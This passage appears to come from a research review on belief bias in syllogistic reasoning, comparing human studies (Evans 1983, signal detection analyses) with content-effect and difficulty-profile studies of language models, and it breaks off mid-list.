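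A content effect also does not show whether belief interferes with the reasoning or only makes the respondent more willing to say "valid". Psychologists have argued about this for decades, and their arguments apply to language models almost unchanged.

### Crossing validity with belief

Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, introduced the design that most later studies use. Students read short passages containing premises of the form "no A are B, some C are B". It follows that some C are not A, but not that some A are not C. By exchanging two terms, the researchers could therefore produce all four combinations of validity and belief:

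| | Believable: "some addictive things are not cigarettes" | Unbelievable: "some cigarettes are not addictive" |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | No cigarettes are inexpensive, some addictive things are inexpensive | No addictive things are inexpensive, some cigarettes are inexpensive |
| Invalid | No addictive things are inexpensive, some cigarettes are inexpensive | No cigarettes are inexpensive, some addictive things are inexpensive |

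Neither conversion nor atmosphere can explain differences between these cells. Reversing a *no* or *some* premise does not change its meaning, and atmosphere favors a *some … not* conclusion in every case.

The table gives the percentage of arguments that the students accepted as valid in each of the three experiments.

| Experiment | Students | Valid, believable | Valid, unbelievable | Invalid, believable | Invalid, unbelievable |
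|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 92 | 46 | 92 | 8 |
| 2 | 64 | 86 | 62 | 66 | 13 |
| 3 | 32 | 91 | 53 | 67 | 6 |

Logic and belief both had large effects on whether arguments were accepted, and belief mattered more for invalid arguments than for valid ones. In the first experiment, a believable conclusion raised acceptance by 84 percentage points for invalid arguments and by 46 for valid ones.

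In *The source of belief bias effects in syllogistic reasoning*, Newstead, Pollard and colleagues describe the two main explanations for this difference. According to *selective scrutiny*, people check the logic only when they find the conclusion unbelievable. According to *misinterpreted necessity*, they misunderstand what it means for a conclusion to follow necessarily, and rely on belief when the premises allow a conclusion without requiring it. Evans and colleagues also suggested that belief may have pulled harder towards accepting conclusions than towards rejecting them. On a seven-point scale, other students had rated the "true" conclusions close to the top but the "false" ones only about one point below the middle.

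The third experiment included two valid arguments that had unbelievable conclusions and differed in the order of their terms. Of the 16 students who accepted one argument, 9 accepted the other, as did 8 of the 16 who rejected the first. If some students had consistently followed logic and others belief, their two answers should have agreed much more often. Logic and belief seem to compete within each person, so a latent class model with one "logical" and one "believing" class would misrepresent how the students reasoned.

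### Does belief change reasoning or only the willingness to accept?

Klauer, Musch and Naumer (2000), in *On Belief Bias in Syllogistic Reasoning*, tried to separate the two with a *processing-tree model*. Winiger, Singmann and Kellen (2018), in *Measuring Belief Bias with Ternary Response Sets*, explain how it works. A person recognizes a valid argument as valid with probability *r*_v, and an invalid one as invalid with probability *r*_i. If reasoning fails, the person guesses "valid" with probability *g*. The acceptance rates are then

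P(accept a valid argument) = *r*_v + (1 − *r*_v)*g*

P(accept an invalid argument) = (1 − *r*_i)*g*.

If belief affects reasoning, *r*_v or *r*_i should differ between believable and unbelievable conclusions. If it affects only the tendency to accept a conclusion, only *g* should differ.

Two acceptance rates are not enough to determine the model's three unknowns. In the first experiment, students accepted 46% of the valid and 8% of the invalid arguments with unbelievable conclusions. Both rates fit the model if students recognize 41% of valid arguments and no invalid ones, and guess "valid" on 8% of the rest. They also fit if students recognize no valid arguments and 83% of invalid ones, and guess "valid" on 46% of the rest. Klauer and colleagues found the same problem in a meta-analysis of 22 studies, where the data were too sparse to decide between the explanations.

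To solve this, they told three groups of people that one sixth, half or five sixths of the arguments were valid. If this information changes only how people guess, each level of belief has six acceptance rates and five unknowns. With the extra data, they concluded that belief does affect reasoning.

Dube, Rotello and Heit challenged that conclusion in 2010 using *signal detection theory*, which psychologists first applied to perception and memory. In this theory, reasoning does not simply succeed or fail. It gives each argument a strength, which varies from one argument to the next but tends to be higher for valid arguments. The person accepts any argument whose strength exceeds a personal threshold, called the criterion. If strengths follow normal distributions with the same spread for valid and invalid arguments, then

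sensitivity = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

criterion = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)],

where *H* is the acceptance rate for valid arguments and *F* the rate for invalid ones. The function *z* converts a proportion into standard deviations of a normal distribution, so *z*(0.50) is 0 and *z*(0.84) is about 1. Sensitivity measures how well the person tells valid from invalid arguments. A lower criterion means that the person accepts more arguments of both kinds.

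Under this theory, comparing percentage-point differences can be misleading. Suppose a person's sensitivity is 1 for all arguments, and they accept 50% of the valid and 16% of the invalid arguments with unbelievable conclusions. With a lower criterion for believable conclusions, they might accept 98% and 84% of those arguments. The gap between valid and invalid arguments shrinks from 34 points to 14, which looks like worse reasoning, but the person can tell them apart equally well in both cases.

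To find out which theory describes people better, Dube and colleagues asked participants how confident they were in each answer. Counting only confident acceptances gives one pair of *H* and *F*, counting hesitant ones as well gives another, and so on. These pairs form a straight line when plotted if the processing-tree model is right, and a curve if signal detection theory is right. Dube and colleagues found a curve, and the points for believable and unbelievable conclusions fell on the same one, so they concluded that belief changes only the criterion.

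### Replies and later evidence

Klauer and Kellen replied in 2011 that the straight line still fits when people answer only "valid" or "invalid", as they do in most studies. They also pointed out that, in signal detection theory, lowering the criterion for believable conclusions has the same effect on answers as making all believable arguments seem stronger, whether valid or not. Lowering the criterion is a change in the decision, while making the arguments seem stronger could be a change in reasoning.

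Pooling data across people can also distort the results. *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (Trippas, Kellen and colleagues, 2018) gives an example of two people who both have a sensitivity of 1 but use different criteria. One accepts 31% of valid and 7% of invalid arguments, and the other accepts 84% and 50%. Their average rates, 57% and 28%, imply a sensitivity of 0.76. If people differ more in their criteria for believable conclusions than for unbelievable ones, pooling would create a difference in sensitivity between the two kinds of conclusion that no individual has.

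Trippas and colleagues, including Dube, therefore reanalyzed 22 studies with confidence ratings from 993 people, allowing for differences between people and between arguments. Across the studies, belief did not generally affect sensitivity. The data also supported the assumption of equal spread, so researchers can reanalyze older human studies without confidence ratings.

For some people and tasks, however, belief seems to affect reasoning. *The neural correlates of belief bias* (a study of brain activity) cites earlier work in which belief affected accuracy when people with higher cognitive ability had unlimited time to solve complex syllogisms. In *Using forced choice to test belief bias in syllogistic reasoning*, participants saw two arguments and picked the valid one, so a general willingness to say "valid" could not help them. Belief had no effect in the first two experiments, but when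 participants could view only one set of premises at a time, they were more accurate with unbelievable conclusions.

Winiger and colleagues returned to the processing-tree model and added "I don't know" as a possible answer. This gives four independent response rates at each level of belief, enough to estimate the model's four unknowns. With 354 participants, they found strong evidence that belief changed guessing, but the evidence on whether it changed reasoning was inconclusive.

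### The first broad test of language models

In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022), Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues gave people and language models the same newly written problems. The study, published in a journal in 2024, covers five models that are now old, including GPT-3.5 and versions of PaLM 2.

People and all five models judged syllogisms more accurately when belief and logic agreed. People and three of the models also showed an interaction like the one from 1983. They tended to accept arguments with believable conclusions whether or not the arguments were valid, but their judgments depended more on validity when the conclusion was unbelievable. Lampinen and colleagues found no such interaction in Chinchilla or the smaller PaLM 2 model.

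The size of the effect depended on the task. With simple inferences, such as what follows if puddles are bigger than seas, belief had no detectable effect on accuracy. In the third task, the Wason selection task, the solver chooses which cards to turn over to check a rule. People and three of the models did significantly better when the rule described a realistic situation than when it was arbitrary.

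Lampinen and colleagues also compared accuracy on individual syllogisms. The syllogisms that people found harder tended to be harder for the models too, even among those with the same combination of validity and belief. So the models and people share some source of difficulty besides whether logic and belief agree. But the relationship was weak. The reported statistic, *t*(345) = 4.98, corresponds to a partial correlation of about 0.26, which would account for about 7% of the remaining variation.

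### A single index for ten models

Bertolazzi and colleagues measured content effects in ten models in 2025, with and without written reasoning. They used 1,280 arguments covering all 64 syllogism forms, of which 384 served as the test set. Their plausible conclusions were true in the real world, such as "some dogs are canines", and their implausible ones were false. The content-effect index is

CE = ½[(A_vp − A_vi) + (A_ii − A_ip)],

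where A is accuracy, the first letter of the subscript stands for valid or invalid, and the second for plausible or implausible. Since accuracy on invalid arguments is the share rejected, the index equals the average increase in acceptance that a plausible conclusion brings. It is 1 if the model accepts all plausible conclusions and no others, and 0 if plausibility makes no difference on average.

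The middle columns below split the index into its two parts, in percentage points.

| Model | Increase for valid arguments | Increase for invalid arguments | CE, direct answer | CE, written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71 | 12 | 0.418 | 0.147 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 60 | 12 | 0.361 | 0.072 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 39 | 31 | 0.348 | 0.095 |
| Qwen3 4B | 29 | 10 | 0.194 | 0.003 |
| Qwen3 8B | 29 | 15 | 0.218 | 0.014 |
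| Qwen3 14B | 36 | 6 | 0.213 | 0.017 |
| Qwen3 32B | 6 | 6 | 0.063 | 0.064 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 28 | 15 | 0.213 | 0.104 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 16 | 10 | 0.129 | −0.006 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 24 | 12 | 0.182 | 0.021 |

Written reasoning reduced the average index from 0.23 to 0.05, although the small effect in Qwen3 32B did not change. Every model's accuracy rose to at least 89%.

When the models answered directly, the plausibility of the conclusion affected judgments of valid arguments more than invalid ones in nine of the ten models, and about equally in the tenth. People show the opposite pattern. Averaging the two effects hides this difference. It also gives Qwen3 14B and Gemma 3 4B the same score of 0.213, although Qwen3 14B accepted 9% of the invalid arguments with plausible conclusions and Gemma 3 4B accepted 32%.

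### What the index hides in Qwen3 14B

Qwen3 14B's direct answers show how much depends on the statistical model:

| | Accepted when valid | Accepted when invalid | Sensitivity | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible conclusion | 97.3% | 9.2% | 3.3 | −0.3 |
| Implausible conclusion | 60.9% | 2.9% | 2.2 | 0.8 |

For plausible conclusions, *z*(0.973) is 1.93 and *z*(0.092) is −1.33, so sensitivity (their difference) is about 3.3 and the criterion (minus half their sum) is −0.3. By this calculation, implausible conclusions make Qwen3 14B less likely to answer "valid" and worse at telling valid from invalid arguments. The index of 0.213 combines both changes, so a model whose criterion moved but whose sensitivity stayed the same could get the same score.

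The shift in the criterion is better established than the fall in sensitivity. The percentages imply that Qwen3 14B rejected only two valid arguments with plausible conclusions and accepted only three invalid ones with implausible conclusions, so a few different answers would change *z* considerably. The test arguments are not fully independent, because they reuse ten sets of words. If they were, the fall in sensitivity would be about 2.5 times its standard error and the shift in the criterion about five times. Bertolazzi and colleagues picked each conclusion at random from the suitable ones, so the plausible and implausible sets may contain different mixtures of quantifiers. Evans and colleagues avoided this by using *some … not* throughout.

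A more basic problem is the assumption that strengths are equally spread for valid and invalid arguments. Without it, at least two other accounts reproduce the same four acceptance rates:

| Account | What plausibility changes | Fitted values |
|---|---|---|
| Signal detection, equal spread | Sensitivity and criterion | As in the previous table |
| Signal detection, valid arguments about a third as spread out as invalid ones | Criterion only | The threshold rises from 1.3 to 1.9 standard deviations above the average invalid argument |
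| Processing tree | Guessing only | The model recognizes 44% of valid and 90% of invalid arguments, and guesses "valid" 95% of the time for plausible conclusions and 31% for implausible ones |

In the last two accounts, plausibility does not affect the ability to reason. Each account has four adjustable quantities to fit four acceptance rates, so every account will fit them.

Confidence ratings would help choose between them. A six-point scale gives five pairs of *H* and *F* for each kind of conclusion, enough to estimate the spread instead of assuming it. Equal spread was a good approximation for people, but it may not be for language models. For open models, researchers could use the probability of the word "valid" as a graded rating, provided they check that it rises with the strength of the argument. Even with ratings, they could not tell a lower criterion from a general increase in the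 strength of plausible arguments, as Klauer and Kellen pointed out.

### Validity and plausibility inside the models

Bertolazzi and colleagues therefore also looked at the models' *activations*, the lists of numbers that each layer of a network computes as it processes text. They took the activations at the last token before the answer, averaged them for arguments that a model called valid, and subtracted the average for those it called invalid. This difference is a validity direction in the space of activations. They found a plausibility direction in the same way, from the model's judgments of whether single statements were true or false.

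The two directions were similar. Their *cosine similarity*, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, ranged from about 0.5 to 0.64 in Qwen2.5 32B and Qwen3 14B, the two models the paper presents in most detail. For comparison, the researchers also found directions for whether a request was harmful and whether one term was broader than another. The cosine similarity between these directions and the validity direction was between −0.17 and 0.13.

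The directions could also change answers. Adding or subtracting the validity direction in a late layer reversed nearly all judgements of validity. The plausibility direction reversed more than 75% of them in at least one layer of most models, and the validity direction had a similar effect on judgements of truth. Qwen3 4B was the only exception, with about half of its answers changing. The researchers always chose the sign that pushed against the model's original answer, so these figures measure how much the directions can control answers, not how often plausibility decides answers without this intervention.

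Across 57 combinations of model and prompt, the content effect was about 0.06 larger for each 0.1 increase in the similarity between the directions. But similarity was no lower when the models reasoned in writing, even though the content effect was much smaller, so similarity alone cannot explain why written reasoning helps.

"Valid" and "true" are also both words of approval, while "harmless" and "broader term" are not, or are less clearly so. Part of the overlap might therefore reflect a general tendency to approve of a statement. A control task with yes-or-no questions unrelated to truth or logic, such as whether a sentence contains more than ten words, would help rule this out. Bertolazzi and colleagues suggest instead that the overlap arises because valid arguments in ordinary text usually have true premises, so training data may rarely contain validity without truth.

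They also tried to remove the content effect by adding the difference between a model's average activations in the validity task and in the truth task. This removed most of the effect in Qwen2.5 32B, lowering the index from 0.348 to 0.072, but accuracy rose only from 81.6% to 82.2%.

### Fourteen models and a confounded measure

In December 2025, Poddar and colleagues compared content effects in 14 models. They subtracted accuracy on *incongruent* arguments, where belief and logic disagree, from accuracy on *congruent* ones, where the two agree. The difference was positive for 12 models and averaged 10.8 percentage points. It was below 2 points for the four most accurate models and negative for two others.

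They chose accuracy over signal detection partly because their models answered only "correct" or "incorrect", without confidence ratings. But Dube and colleagues had objected to analyses of exactly this kind of answer. Their objection matters here because the test also counted conclusions with invented words as unbelievable. The published totals imply 18 valid and 20 invalid arguments with believable conclusions, but 58 valid and 64 invalid arguments with unbelievable ones. Most congruent arguments were therefore invalid and most incongruent ones valid, so a respondent that rejected everything would score 78% on the congruent arguments and 26% on the incongruent ones, an apparent belief bias of 52 points.

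The last column below gives the difference expected if each model accepted valid and invalid arguments at its overall rates, regardless of belief.

| Model | Valid accepted | Invalid accepted | Reported difference | Expected without any effect of belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 16% | 2% | +46.9 | +43 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47% | 9% | +31.6 | +23 |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | 43% | 0.3% | +28.0 | +30 |
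| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 87% | 9% | +12.5 | +2 |
| Qwen3-Next Instruct | 89% | 29% | −7.9 | −10 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 93% | 54% | −13.7 | −25 |

Across the 14 models, the expected difference averages about 7 points, roughly two thirds of the reported effect. Llama 3.2 3B has the largest reported belief bias mainly because it rejects nearly every argument. Gemma 3 27B's reported difference is negative, as if it were biased against belief, but it is less negative than the model's readiness to accept arguments would predict, which suggests an ordinary belief bias. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite provides better evidence of a content effect than some models with much larger reported differences.

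### The SemEval-2026 task

SemEval, a yearly series of shared tests for language technology, included a task on this problem in 2026. Akinfaderin and Diallo (2026), in *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11*, describe it as participants. The part they entered had 960 syllogisms, with between 234 and 246 in each combination of validity and belief. The score was

accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + CE)),

with accuracy and the content effect both in percentage points. With no content effect, the score equals accuracy. An effect of a single point reduces it by 41%, while an increase from 10 to 11 points reduces it by less than 3%, so differences among systems with small effects matter most.

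Akinfaderin and Diallo combined the votes of five language-model classifiers and used a theorem prover, a program that checks logical proofs, to decide 3–2 votes. The combination had an accuracy of 94.3%, a content effect of 2.85 and an average score of 41.9. They also tested the prover without the vote, using a language model only to translate each argument into logic. This version accepted 50.5% of valid arguments with believable conclusions and 53.9% of those with unbelievable ones. For invalid arguments, the figures were 2.0% and 2.8%.

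The prover's content effect would be about −0.02, close to zero, on the index used by Bertolazzi and colleagues. The task's measure gave it 26.3 points, so that measure must also respond to the gap in accuracy between valid and invalid arguments. A large "content effect" on this task does not necessarily mean that belief influenced the answers.

The prover applied exact logical rules, and the system's mistakes came from the translation. One argument began with the premise that there are no humans that are not made of glass, which means all humans are made of glass. The language model missed the double negative and translated the premise as a *no* statement, so the prover rejected a valid argument. Because of such errors, the system was wrong on nearly half of the valid arguments, even though it had almost no belief bias.

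## Reading a strategy from which items are hard

The errors of Akinfaderin and Diallo's theorem prover came from the translation. This could be seen in which arguments are hard for the system, because their difficulty would depend on how awkwardly they are worded rather than on how complicated their logic is.

Other strategies also make particular items hard. A step-by-step procedure has more chances to go wrong on items that need more steps. A heuristic based on familiarity, such as giving the answer that usually follows similar text, should fail more often when the wording or the right answer is rare. A difficulty profile can therefore be useful even for yes-or-no questions, which have only one wrong answer.

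### Difficulty as a sum of features

In 1973 the psychologist Gerhard Fischer turned this idea into the *linear logistic test model*. It starts from the ability model that Tan and colleagues used, known as the Rasch model, in which the probability of a right answer depends on ability minus difficulty, θ − δ. Instead of estimating δ separately for every item, Fischer's model builds it from the item's features. For syllogisms, it might be

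δ = c + η₁ × steps + η₂ × surprisal + η₃ × conflict.

*Surprisal* is the negative logarithm of a text's probability, so rare wording has high surprisal. Conflict is 1 if belief and logic disagree and 0 otherwise. The weights η, which are the same for all items, show how much each feature adds to an item's difficulty.

Suppose two respondents both have an ability of 3. One follows a procedure, so four extra steps add 2 to an item's difficulty. The other relies on familiarity, so rare wording adds 2.

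| Item | Accuracy with the procedure | Accuracy with familiarity |
|---|---|---|
| 2 steps, common wording | 95% | 95% |
| 6 steps, common wording | 73% | 95% |
| 2 steps, rare wording | 95% | 73% |
| 6 steps, rare wording | 73% | 73% |

Both average 84%, but they can be distinguished by the two middle rows. If every long problem in a test also had rare wording, only the first and last rows would remain, and the weights for steps and surprisal could not be identified separately.

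The number of steps may also need a logarithmic scale. If each step fails independently 1% of the time, ten steps produce an error about 10% of the time, so the error rate is roughly proportional to the number of steps. In that case the logarithm is a better feature, with a weight close to 1. The fine-tuned Llama model in the 2024 study by Bertolazzi and colleagues did not follow this pattern. Its error rate was 1% with two premises, which take one inference. At that rate, four premises, which take three inferences, should produce errors about 3% of the time, but the actual rate was 15%. Longer chains were also less familiar to that model, so the number of steps and familiarity changed together.

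Fischer's model assumes that the listed features explain all of an item's difficulty. Researchers can check this by comparing the model with a Rasch model that gives every item its own difficulty. Fischer's model also assumes that the weights are the same for all respondents. If half of a group followed one strategy in the table and half followed the other, the fitted model would give positive weights to both features, as if each respondent were sensitive to both. Researchers can avoid this by combining the model with latent classes, each with its own weights.

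### Logical form and text probability

*Logical forms complement probability in understanding language model (and human) performance* (Wang and Shi, 2025) tests whether logical form helps predict difficulty once the probability of the text is known. Wang and Shi filled 24 logical forms with the same 1,000 pairs of everyday activities to make 24,000 yes-or-no questions. For example, if Jane is watching a show or John is reading a book, and Jane isn't watching a show, can we infer that John is reading a book? The 24 forms come from four argument patterns, each in a valid and an invalid version, and each version with plain, "may" or "must" statements.

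They measured the accuracy of ten open models as the probability of the right answer divided by the total probability of "yes" and "no". They then fitted a regression to the valid forms, with the argument pattern, the type of statement and the question's *perplexity* (the exponential of its average surprisal per token) as predictors. The form of the argument helped predict accuracy even after controlling for perplexity. Questions with "may" were easier than plain ones, and those with "must" were harder.

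The table averages the results for the ten models, which are now old, and adds those for people.

| Argument | Valid? | Models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| If not P then Q; not P; so Q | Yes | 66% | 90% |
| P or Q; not P; so Q | Yes | 61% | 69% |
| If not P then Q; not Q; so P | Yes | 36% | 63% |
| P or Q; Q; so not P | No | 61% | 59% |
| If not P then Q; P; so not Q | No | 69% | 41% |
| If not P then Q; Q; so not P | No | 54% | 23% |

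The valid arguments had the same order of difficulty for models and people. But across all six rows, the correlation between the two columns is only about 0.1. People did much worse on the invalid arguments, perhaps because they said "yes" too readily. A study that tested only valid arguments would have made the models look much more like people.

The design also allows a shortcut. Every valid argument has an affirmative conclusion and every invalid one has a negated conclusion, so a respondent could score 100% by accepting affirmative conclusions and rejecting negated ones, without using the premises. OpenAI's o1 scored 93% on a sample of the questions, but that score alone does not show that it reasoned from the premises.

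An effect of text probability doesn't prove that a model uses a familiarity heuristic either, because a general procedure can also fail if the model misreads unusual wording. Changing how common the *answer* is while keeping the question almost the same gives better evidence. McCoy and colleagues did this in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) with the letter-counting test, where GPT-4 did far worse when the answer was 29 than when it was 30. Counting to 29 takes one fewer step, so a counting procedure cannot explain the gap. In a 2024 follow-up, they found that o1, an early reasoning-trained model, did much better overall but was still more accurate on common tasks and answers, and wrote less reasoning for them.

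### Reasoning length and human response times

Psychologists have long used response times to measure difficulty, and the length of a model's written reasoning may be a rough equivalent. In *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2025) gave people and reasoning-trained models the same problems, of seven kinds, and compared people's response times with the number of tokens in the models' reasoning. They counted tokens because a model's speed depends mostly on the hardware (MIT News, *The cost of thinking*). Arithmetic took the least time and the fewest tokens, and ARC puzzles took the most of both.

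For DeepSeek-R1, the correlation between response time and reasoning length averaged 0.57 within tasks and was 0.97 across the seven task averages. The second figure comes from only seven points, and almost any measure of effort would rank ARC puzzles above simple sums. The correlation within tasks is more useful for diagnosis, because candidate strategies lead to different predictions about problems of the same kind.

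Part of that correlation may come from reading, since longer problems take people longer to read and may give a model more text to repeat. In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (Arthur, 2026), 120 people and eight models read the beginning and end of a short story and chose which of two explanations better connected them. Problem length alone correlated with people's response time at 0.67. With the effect of length removed, the correlation between response time and reasoning length was 0.55 for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and 0.33 for DeepSeek-R1. It was 0.20 for DeepSeek-V3, which was not trained as a reasoning model, but the difference between the two DeepSeek models was not statistically significant.

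Critics doubt that length measures effort at all, because models write lengthy reasoning even for 2 + 2 and because raising GPT-OSS-120B's effort setting barely changed its accuracy on five of six tasks. Hu and Wang (2026) review these objections in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*. They tried three effort settings and found similar correlations between reasoning length and human times at each, which they take as a sign that the match is a stable result of training. But on some tasks the setting hardly changed the length of the reasoning, so the correlations were unlikely to change much.

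Models can also learn to write at length without finding the same problems hard that humans do. *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (2026) examined models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. Their average correlation with human times was 0.34, while DeepSeek-R1's was 0.64.

People and models may take longer on the same problems but use the extra time differently. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, reanalysed the ARC data and compared successful and failed attempts at the same puzzle. People's successful attempts lasted about 27% longer than their failed ones, partly because people who failed had sometimes given up early. Models reasoned longer in their failed attempts. Each model attempted each puzzle only once, so this comparison is between different models, not repeated attempts by the same model. On a set of relational reasoning problems,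 whether the models' failed attempts were longer or shorter than their successful ones depended on how Wang fitted the regression.

### Difficulty for models and for people

Predicting how hard an item is for people is a different task from solving it. A model might correctly predict that students struggle with fractions, yet solve every fraction problem itself. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, tested more than 20 models on both tasks, using 4,183 exam questions that students had answered.

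For the judgments, each model saw the question with its correct answer and estimated the difficulty. The rank correlation between these estimates and the difficulty for students averaged 0.28, ranging from 0.13 for medical questions to 0.41 for mathematics. GPT-4.1 did best, at 0.44, and the newer GPT-5 reached 0.34. Li and colleagues then had the models answer the questions, treated them as a class of students and fitted a Rasch model to their right and wrong answers. The resulting difficulties matched the students' even less well than the judgments had, and many questions that were hard for students were easy for the models. The models were also close to chance at predicting which questions they would get wrong. Only the difficulties based on the models' answers are evidence about the strategies the models use.

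Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, fitted the Rasch model on a much larger scale, with at least 4,300 models for each of six benchmarks. They compared the difficulties with features such as school grade, expert ratings and the number of solution steps, and mostly found weak correlations. The number of steps correlated with difficulty at 0.49 in GSM8K, a set of school word problems, but at −0.08 in MATH, a set of competition problems. Models could still be solving MATH problems step by step, because MATH covers many topics and a short solution that depends on an unusual idea can be harder than a long routine one. A researcher would have to hold such differences constant to estimate the weight for steps. Kordi and colleagues also used measures of what people expect to be hard, not people's error rates.

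Arthur did have people's answers and found a much closer match. The share of models that got an item right correlated at 0.67 with the share of people who got it right, again after removing the effect of length. The weak item-by-item relationship that Lampinen and colleagues found for syllogisms falls between these two results. The range is unsurprising because the studies differ in their items, models and how precisely they measured difficulty.

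### Correcting for noise

Imprecise measurement lowers a correlation. The *reliability* of a difficulty profile is the correlation between two independent measurements of it, for instance from two random halves of the respondents. If the errors in the human and model profiles are unrelated, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(human reliability × model reliability).

If the true correlation is 0.8 and the reliabilities are 0.9 and 0.5, the observed correlation is 0.8 × √(0.9 × 0.5), or about 0.54. A researcher who ignored the noise would think that difficulty for humans explains 29% of the variation in difficulty for the model (0.54²), when the true figure is 64% (0.8²).

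More samples raise the reliability. If one answer per item gives a reliability of *R*, the average of *n* answers has a reliability of

*nR* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*R*).

Averaging four answers per item would raise the model's reliability from 0.5 to 0.8, and the observed correlation from 0.54 to 0.68. In Arthur's study, averaging the reasoning lengths from 25 runs of GPT-OSS-20B raised the correlation with human times from 0.41 to 0.55. Some of that increase may come from the difference in temperature, which was 0 for the single run and 1 for the 25 runs.

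Dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities corrects for noise only if the reliability estimates are accurate. If the researcher in the example estimated the model's reliability as 0.3 instead of 0.5, the corrected correlation would be 1.04, which is impossible.

### Why matching difficulty does not show a shared strategy

Respondents who use different strategies can have highly correlated accuracy profiles, even when the correlation is measured perfectly. On the balance scale, a child who uses the weight first rule gets 100% on four of the six problem types and 0% on the other two. A child who muddles through gets 100% on three types and 33% on the other three. The correlation between these profiles is 0.71 because both children find the simple problems easy, even though they approach conflict problems differently.

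Two respondents can also share a strategy without finding the same items hard. If both used the same general procedure and made occasional random slips, each would have a nearly constant error rate across items, and any small differences between items would be uncorrelated across the two respondents.

Flawed items can also make models' and people's errors correlate. In Arthur's study, people were right only 49% of the time on items that at least three quarters of the models missed, no better than guessing between the two explanations. Arthur suggests that such shared errors are evidence of reasoning rather than memorisation. But some of these items may have two good explanations or an incorrect answer key, which would lower the accuracy of both models and people, whatever their strategies.

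Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026) warn in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* that a model can fit human data well overall and still fail on the few comparisons that separate the theories. For example, a respondent could match a rule on five of six equally sized problem types and differ on the one that separates it from other rules. Comparing the weights in Fischer's model is therefore better than comparing whole profiles. If extra steps make items harder for people but not for a language model, the two probably use different strategies, even if their profiles correlate because both have trouble with rare words.

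### Agreement on the same wrong answer

A stricter test measures how often the two respondents give the same wrong answer on items they both get wrong. The items need at least three options, because with two, as in Arthur's study, respondents who are both wrong always agree.

Some agreement is due to chance, and the usual correction is

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

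Suppose a person and a model both miss 20 syllogisms with nine options each, and give the same wrong answer on 12 of them, or 60%. Picking at random among the eight wrong options would produce 12.5% agreement, so their agreement corrected for chance is 0.54. But suppose that half of each respondent's errors are "nothing follows" and the rest are spread evenly over the other seven wrong options. The expected agreement is then 0.5² + 7 × (0.5/7)², or 29%, and the corrected value drops to 0.44. The second calculation is fairer, because a shared tendency to give one answer is weak evidence of how either respondent handles a particular syllogism.

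Agreement is most informative when each wrong option corresponds to a particular mistake. In *ADAGE* (Haj Ahmed and Grissom, 2026), models must choose the proverb that fits a short scene. Of the three wrong options, one has a similar theme to the right proverb, one is close to it by an automatic similarity measure, and one is unrelated. Models chose the related proverbs more often than the unrelated one. On one Japanese question, four of the seven models that answered wrongly picked the proverb that was close by the automatic measure, as they would if they relied on surface similarity.

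Agreement still cannot distinguish strategies that lead to the same mistake, such as the four heuristics that all predict the conclusion "no A are C" from the premises "no A are B" and "all B are C".

### When a model makes almost no errors

All these methods need errors, and strong models make few on standard reasoning problems. Wang left arithmetic out of the reanalysis because every reasoning-trained model scored close to 100%. Such uniformly high accuracy could come from a general procedure, memorised answers, or a heuristic that happens to work on every item in the test.

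More sampling is an expensive solution. Telling an accuracy of 90% on one type of item from 60% on another takes about 30 independent answers of each type. Telling 99% from 98% takes about 2,300 of each. (Both figures assume the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference.)

Harder items are usually the better choice. In *RIDE*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) estimated the difficulty of 2,000 mathematics questions from the answers of 35 models, and used the results to train another model to rewrite problems to make them harder. Accuracy on rewritten competition problems fell by an average of about 22%, and even GPT-5 did worse. But a rewritten problem may have more steps, stranger wording and larger numbers all at once, so the drop in accuracy does not show which of these caused the errors. To identify a strategy, a researcher should instead increase one feature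 at a time, for example by adding premises to a syllogism while keeping the vocabulary the same.

Preventing the model from writing out its reasoning also produces more errors. But this changes the system being tested, and a heuristic that appears only in immediate answers may play no part when the model can write out its reasoning.

Reasoning length can vary even when every answer is right. A researcher can apply Fischer's approach to the logarithm of the number of tokens, instead of to difficulty, to estimate how much each feature lengthens the reasoning. Hu and Wang checked whether models wrote more for subtraction than for addition, for sums with a carry than for sums without one, for three numbers than for two, and for two-digit numbers than for one-digit numbers. The harder version had the longer reasoning in 47 of 48 comparisons.

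Some of these differences may arise simply because a model that repeats the problem writes more tokens when there are more numbers to repeat. This is less likely to explain the carry comparison, since 27 + 15 is no longer than 21 + 15. When problems were written in digits, GPT-OSS-120B wrote significantly more tokens for sums with a carry, as expected if it added column by column. People also took longer on these sums. The smaller GPT-OSS-20B did not show this effect reliably.

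## Whether more capable models make more human-like errors

Researchers at Oxford studied whether language models' errors become more human-like as the models improve. They compared models' wrong answers with the mistakes that the erotetic theory of reasoning, a psychological theory, predicts people will make. A larger share of the stronger models' errors matched these predictions, but that share can rise for several reasons.

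### Premises as questions and answers

One of the theory's examples is about a card game. Either Mary has an ace and some other player has a king, or John has a queen and some other player has a jack. Sally has a king. Does it follow that Mary has an ace?

Richardson, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Language Models Produce More Human-Like Errors*, cite unpublished data in which 60% of people said yes. The correct answer is no, because Sally could have a king while John has a queen and another player has a jack.

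Koralus and Mascarenhas (2013), in *The Erotetic Theory of Reasoning*, explain mistakes of this kind by the way people combine premises:

1. The reasoner treats the first premise as a question. Is this the situation with Mary's ace and a king, or the one with John's queen and a jack?
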